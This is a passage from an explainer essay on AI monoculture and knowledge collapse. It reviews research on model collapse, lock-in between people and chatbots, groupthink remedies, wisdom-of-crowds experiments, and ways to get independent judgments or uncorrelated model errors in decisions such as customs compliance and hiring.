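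Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the full curve with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two curves are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI answers cost the same as traditional research, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. The paper describes the last distance as 3.2 times the first, but these figures make it more than four times.

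This result assumes that AI makes common ideas easier to find but not rare ones. A tool that made rare ideas easier to find could have the opposite effect. The Decoder explains that people in the simulation can prevent much of the damage if they see enough value in seeking out varied sources. Similar answers alone aren't enough to cause a collapse. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that the danger arises when a few models that give similar answers also become people's main way of finding information.

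*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a different model, in which people stop producing shared knowledge because AI does the work that used to generate it. The model's prediction depends on how much people reduce their effort as AI improves, but nobody measured this for the model. It also assumes that AI can't create general knowledge. The critique is right that this assumption is increasingly hard to defend, but it still accepts that people may invest too little in knowledge that mainly benefits others.

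### Is there a "vicious cycle"?

The research behind headlines about AI and knowledge collapse is more encouraging than the headlines themselves. In October 2026, for example, TechRadar's headline for Cawley's *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (2026) warned that a "vicious cycle" could cause global knowledge collapse. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on 155 topics, with 200 differently worded requests per topic. They split the answers into about 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of different claims.

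Among models released between late 2022 and 2025, newer ones generally gave more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen. If a vicious cycle was already narrowing their output, other improvements outweighed it. But every model gave less varied information than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. GPT-5, the model with the most varied output, averaged 2,621 effective claims, compared with 3,110 for search.

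That makes search 18.7% more varied than GPT-5. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison, describing GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than search, when the correct figure is about 16%.

Few people read 40 web pages on a topic or ask a model about it in 200 ways, so the gap is a better measure of what a whole population could see than of what one user learns. False claims also count as distinct claims, so greater variety doesn't always mean better information.

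Letting a model search the web before answering raised its effective number of claims from an average of about 940 to about 1,600. Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if AI-written text came to dominate the web. That could start a cycle, but they didn't test whether one exists.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated part of such a cycle and found that models' answers collapsed when the pages they retrieved were ones they had written. It also points out that software for detecting AI-written text might not help. A journalist could ask ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then write an article about them unaided, so the text would be human-written but the model would still have chosen the films. Journalists who all rely on Google's top results can cause the same narrowing, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

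### The lock-in hypothesis

People and AI could also confirm each other's mistakes until new evidence no longer changes anyone's mind. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, call this outcome lock-in and describe it with a mathematical model. One AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every person makes a new, imperfect measurement and combines it with the AI's estimate, and the AI updates its estimate from theirs. The group locks in a false belief if

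number of people × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough for lock-in.

Lock-in happens because people treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already reflects their opinions. They count those opinions again, and the AI then learns from the result. New measurements add roughly the same amount of evidence each round, but above the threshold the recycled evidence grows exponentially, so early errors eventually outweigh everything people observe later.

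The threshold is low for a large group only because the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1 divided by the number of people, and the condition would become λ₂ > 1. A large group would then lock in a false belief only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking can counteract lock-in.

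In one set of simulations, 100 AI agents consulted an AI authority that could see all their beliefs. On all four topics tested, the agents' views moved together toward one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, since AI agents often conform even when nothing is at stake.

Their real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of messages that 167,062 people sent to a chatbot over one year. The researchers looked mainly at ideas related to morality, politics or religion. The variety of these ideas fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend in variety turned downward on three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

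The result was less clear for individuals. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two effects were statistically significant. A new version could also change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as early-stage and call for randomized experiments.

Social pressure could also lock people into relying on AI, whatever they believe. Primary's *Language models could trigger sudden shifts toward persistent cognitive dependence* (2026) describes Ricard Solé's model, which uses equations from epidemiology. In the model, social pressure and the habit of letting AI do one's thinking can tip a whole population into lasting dependence.

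### Models trained on model output

Model collapse is the decline in quality that can follow when developers repeatedly train models on model output. Repeated copying can destroy rare information even if no one copy is much worse than the last. Suppose a fact appears once in a large collection of text, and a model produces a new collection of the same size by picking items from the old one at random, with repeats allowed. There is a 37% chance that the new collection will lack the fact. After ten rounds, the chance is about 84%, and once the fact is gone, further copying can't bring it back.

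Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether using several models slows this decline. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. They then pooled the text the copies wrote, divided it among them again and repeated the process for ten rounds.

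A single model did best at first because it could learn from all the text, but as in March's simulation, the early leader did worse later. Its lead lasted only two or three rounds, and the group of four did best over all ten. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little text, but it improved over time. When the researchers extended the experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising. Single-model systems collapsed more severely when the model was larger.

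Collapse was so fast mainly because each round replaced all the human text with model output. When Hodel and West kept 10% of the text in each round human-written, the decline slowed, although the number of models made a bigger difference. Caswell (2026) reports in *The internet is full of AI slop* that other research suggests even a tiny amount of human data may prevent collapse. Real developers can keep their old human-written text and add new text to it, so their models should be less likely to collapse than the researchers' single model.

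*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) notes that repeatedly training a model on its own output can improve it while narrowing what it does.

### Can variety come back?

Cultures may resist becoming too uniform because people want to be distinctive. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* ("Is AI homogenizing culture and cognition?"; 刘, 2026) cites the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, who is optimistic on historical grounds. Globalization has reduced the number of languages, but new cultures keep emerging on a smaller scale. According to the report, people are also already avoiding words that sound like AI so that readers won't think a machine wrote their work.

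The decline of words such as "delve" in conference papers fits this account. But a wrong answer about a customs rule doesn't sound like AI, so an importer won't question it just to be distinctive.

AI can also add options that people had missed. The creativity researcher Alwin de Rooij, quoted in the same report, says that models can lead people away from their usual ways of thinking as well as toward ordinary ideas. When researchers combine models with evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary and select candidate solutions, they can find algorithms and game strategies that people hadn't imagined. This kind of search can test candidates directly, which the members of March's organization couldn't do. But if everyone then adopts the same discovery, variety may fall again.

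People's ability to recover from a shared mistake depends partly on whether they can still learn without AI. Rogers' paradox shows why. Copying takes less effort than finding things out, so more people copy. Fewer people then check whether the world has changed, so copied knowledge goes out of date. Eventually copying works no better than learning for oneself, and the population as a whole gains nothing from being able to copy.

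*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could also learn from an AI that tracked the population's average belief. The paradox persisted, but it disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves when copying failed. That works only if people can tell that copying has failed and still know how to learn for themselves. Collins and colleagues also studied how reliance on AI can erode that ability.

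### How much time the evidence covers

The studies cover very different lengths of time:

| Evidence | Time covered |
|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, messages to chatbots | One year |
| Wright and colleagues, answers from models | About three years of model releases |
| Hodel and West, retrained models | 10 to 20 rounds of training |
| Peterson, simulated public knowledge | Nine simulated generations |

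These simulations can show that a process leads to collapse, but not when, because a round or a generation in them has no fixed length. Nine generations could pass within a few years if each is a new version of a model, but would take more than two centuries if each is a generation of people.

ChatGPT has been available for only four years, which is too short to show whether AI causes lasting rigidity. Most experienced compliance officers learned their job before its release and can still look up a customs rule for themselves, so researchers can't yet study a firm whose senior staff all learned the job from the same AI model.

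## What keeps judgments independent?

Committing to a view before hearing anyone else's protects people from social influence. To protect their judgments from a common cause, such as a shared AI model, they need to draw on different sources. Researchers have run experiments with people to test several ways of reducing social influence, but much of the evidence on reducing AI monoculture comes from theory and simulations.

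### Janis's procedures for meetings

Janis recommended nine procedures for preventing groupthink, based largely on what worked in the Cuban missile crisis and the Marshall Plan. The leader should avoid stating a preference at the start, ask every member to look for problems, and have a devil's advocate attack the majority's case. The organization should give the same question to several groups with different leaders. The main group should sometimes split into subgroups, invite outside experts, and have members try out its ideas on colleagues they trust. If a rival is involved, the group should spend time on the rival's warning signals and possible intentions. Before making a final choice, it should hold a "second-chance" meeting where members air their remaining doubts.

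These procedures have drawbacks, as Janis admitted. Open criticism can prolong a debate when a crisis needs a quick answer, and it can leave people feeling rejected or angry. Outside groups may leak secrets.

Kennedy changed many things at once, so we can't tell from the missile crisis which procedures mattered. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) reviewed more than 60 articles and recommended more tests of ways to prevent groupthink. Having an impartial leader and exchanging facts before preferences have the best support, which comes from the experiments on leaders and hidden profiles.

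### Devil's advocates and people who really disagree

In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of laboratory studies and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. But a devil's advocate helps less than someone who sincerely disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, in which people considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant favored a low amount and learned that two others agreed. A third person either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high amount, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers scripted all the arguments and gave the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate the same ones. When participants later listed their thoughts about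 the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly came up with more support for their original view, while those who had faced sincere dissent considered other possibilities.

Participants may have discounted the devil's advocate because they didn't know what that person really believed. In another experiment, Nemeth's team told some participants the advocate's real opinion, which matched or contradicted the assigned position. Sincere dissent still led to more and better solutions than any version of devil's advocacy. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a sincere dissenter can free others to think for themselves even when the dissenter is wrong.

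Real disagreement also helps people with work experience. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone favored the same option, in others one person disagreed, and some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports their favorite option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly by affecting how confident members were.

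Sincere disagreement can't be ordered, so a manager who wants it on a committee can ask possible members for their views privately, then choose some who disagree. If nobody does, a devil's advocate is probably better than no challenge.

### Seeing other people's estimates

People's judgments can lose their independence without a meeting or any pressure to agree. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders were recorded in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and estimated each answer five times. Depending on the question, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing between rounds. The researchers paid them up to 1.40 Swiss francs for each accurate estimate and nothing for agreeing.

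When students saw others' estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group became hardly more accurate. The right answer also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. An observer counting outward from the middle estimate would have had to include about one more estimate on each side to reach it. Even so, students who saw others' estimates gained more confidence than those who didn't.

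Simon Farrell replied that seeing the estimates had helped the students as individuals, because their own answers became more accurate. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accept this but explain that it is compatible with harm to the group. If we measure errors by squaring them,

average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity

Here diversity is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140. Their average is 110, so its squared error is 100. The individual squared errors average 1,000, and the diversity is 900. After seeing each other's answers, they change their guesses to 105 and 115. The individual squared errors then average 125, but the group's average is still 110. Both people are more accurate than before, but someone who consults them will hear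 two similar answers that are both too high.

Other experiments have found that social influence can make a group more accurate. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* summarizes one in which group estimates improved when people communicated in a decentralized network but got worse in a centralized one.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people to try to reconcile these results. They found that the effect of social influence depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. When a few estimates are enormous, they can ruin the group's average, and giving one person extra influence tends to help because that person is unlikely to be one of the few who guessed wildly. When estimates are spread evenly around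 the middle, equal influence works better.

But a group can often deal with wild guesses without letting members influence one another. The students' first estimates of Switzerland's population density averaged 2,644 people per square kilometer, while the right answer was 184. The median, or middle estimate, was 130. On five of the six questions, the median was closer to the truth than the average. So when estimates are skewed, it makes sense to try combining them differently before giving up their independence.

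### Deciding before asking the AI

Keeping first judgments private can also help people work with AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. In every dataset the researchers examined, this procedure produced more accurate decisions than giving people the AI's advice. The researchers attribute the difference to people's difficulty telling good AI advice from bad.

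To illustrate, suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. Suppose also that people who receive the AI's advice follow it in 80% of the cases where they disagree with it, whether or not it is right.

| How the decision is made | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 70% |
| One person with the AI's advice | 78% |
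| Separate judgments, with a second person breaking ties | 82.6% |
| The same, but the second person copies the AI | 80% |

The procedure needs a second person in 38% of cases, which is expensive. That person also has to judge without the AI, because if they copy the AI's answer, it becomes final every time.

If people are right 70% of the time, following the AI every time would beat this procedure once the AI was right more than about 84% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the procedure would be right only 88.9% of the time, because two people could outvote the AI even when it was right. As models improve, an organization may do better to save independent human judgments for unusual cases or for checking a sample.

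Showing people several AI opinions isn't a reliable substitute. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested this on tasks such as predicting people's incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. Disagreement among the AIs could make people less willing to follow the majority, but it didn't necessarily make their decisions more accurate.

### Adding private information

People who use the same model can still give it different information. An importer might describe exactly what its brackets contain and include a customs inspector's letter that no other firm has. If the rule depends on those details, the ten importers should get different answers. But supplying the details takes time and may expose confidential information, and it won't help if the model misunderstands the rule.

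刘 reports that researchers recommend a similar approach to writing, in which users tell a model about their cultural background or personal style. The closest quantitative test is Dong and Yakura's experiment. When people supplied their own metaphors and AI helped only with the explanation, the metaphors showed no clear loss of variety.

A model can also draw out what people already know. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people's ideas were more varied when a model asked them questions than when it took the lead in a single exchange, and more varied than they had been before the conversation. Ideas were also fairly varied when the model had no special instructions, perhaps partly because people ignored some of the task's requirements, so more variety doesn't always mean more useful ideas.

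### Choosing models that make different mistakes

An organization that wants a second model should test how often both models get the same question wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found that company names are a poor guide to this overlap. Tieman and Markou's method of picking models with less similar answers reduced errors by only about a tenth.

A small test may not show whether two models' errors are independent. Suppose each model gets 10% of customs questions wrong. Both will be wrong on 1% of questions if their errors are independent, and on 4.6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.4. In a test of 200 questions, we would expect two shared errors in the first case and about nine in the second. With 30 questions, we would expect about 0.3 and 1.4, a difference too small to rely on. The importer would therefore need an expert to answer perhaps 200 questions, and would have to repeat the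 test when a vendor updated its model.

### Randomizing some decisions

Employers could also choose at random among equally good models for each decision, as Creel and Hellman propose. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, giving each firm a randomly chosen model cut the share of applicants who got no interviews from 75% to about 20%.

Choosing among models at random can't help someone whom every available model rejects. Suppose two models each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. If ten employers all use the same model, all ten will reject the same 10% of qualified applicants. If each employer instead picks one of the two models at random for each application, the share rejected by all ten falls to about 4.6%, and nearly all of those applicants are people whom both models reject.

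Using two models makes decisions less consistent. The models disagree about 10.8% of qualified applicants, so if two people with identical records apply to the same employer, there is about a 5.4% chance that only one will pass. Accuracy also falls if one model is worse than the other. For example, if the second model wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, the average rate of wrongful rejection rises from 10% to 15%.

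### Getting different mistakes from the same data

Cohen and colleagues proved that several employers with only one dataset to train their models on can still make it unlikely that every model will misjudge the same person, if the training method has a property called replicability.

Training a model usually involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Suppose we keep these choices the same but train a second model on a new sample of people. If the two models nearly always give an applicant the same result, the method is replicable for that applicant.

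It may seem odd that such a stable method could produce models that make different mistakes. But if changing the data rarely changes an applicant's result, any mistakes about that applicant must come mostly from the random choices. Training again with new random choices then gives the applicant another chance. For most datasets,

chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that one model is wrong about the applicant, and it must be below one half. ρ limits how often new data would change the applicant's result. If q is 0.1 and ρ is 0.01, the chance that five models are all wrong is at most 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. This holds for at least 90% of the datasets the employers might have collected. The chance would be 10% if the employers all used one model, and 0.001% if they used five separate datasets.

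Replicability usually takes far more data to provide this protection than separate datasets do. The amount grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 10,000 in this example, while five separate datasets take only five times as much data as one. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate datasets unless there is another reason to want replicability. If employers can't collect more data, they can divide what they have. Two models that each learn from half the data will often make fewer errors in common than one model that learns from all of it makes in total, although each may be less accurate alone.

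New random choices still can't fill gaps in the data. If a kind of applicant makes up one person in 1,000, employers would need data on about 14,000 people to bring the chance of missing that kind entirely down to one in a million. These are mathematical results for yes-or-no decisions, not measurements of real hiring systems.

### Training a model to vary its answers

Reinforcement learning often rewards a model only for the quality of its answers, so the model may learn to repeat one good answer. 刘 describes DARLING, a 2025 training method from Johns Hopkins University that rewards both variety and quality. 刘 gives no figures for its effect. Unlike a reworded prompt, such training could add variety for every user.

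The difference between DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 in Parikh's census suggests that developers can already change this considerably. The census can't show whether DeepSeek intended to increase variety.

Making a model's answers more varied is useful for slogans, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. If the model has never seen the customs rule, the ten importers may get different wrong answers. Those differences could still alert the importers to a problem if they compare them.

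### Why a remedy can fail

Suppose an importer asks an employee to play devil's advocate against shipping without a permit, and the employee asks the firm's usual AI model for arguments. If the model has information about an important exception but gave it too little weight, asking for the other side may bring it out. If the model lacks that information, the employee will probably come back with objections about cost or timing. The firm's committee will then think it has tested its decision, although nobody has mentioned the reason it is wrong. A secret ballot would have the same weakness if every member had relied on that model.

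AI reviewers can create the same false reassurance when they share a blind spot. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a supervisor may take their agreement as proof that the checks worked. It recommends combining models with human review and rule-based checks, and suggests treating unanimous agreement on a new or ambiguous case as a possible warning. The advice is sensible, but *Scaling Sameness* is an explainer and doesn't test it.

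Using different sources can also fail because of social influence. An importer could ask three unrelated models about the rule and get a correct answer from only one, but that answer won't help if the chair says they prefer the majority's answer before anyone has looked at the reasons. The officers should record their own views, get answers from different sources, and then compare the facts and reasoning before anyone argues for a decision.

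### When everyone should get the same answer

Variety is a poor goal for some decisions, such as how to label syringes or how much sales tax to charge. A benefits office should treat people in the same circumstances alike, so choosing a model at random for each claim would be hard to defend.

Organizations can still use independent judgments to decide what the uniform answer should be. Before a customs agency tells all its offices how to interpret a rule, it could ask several lawyers to read the rule separately and without AI. Once they have settled on an interpretation, every office should apply it. Someone who doesn't use the agency's AI model could then recheck a random sample of decisions.
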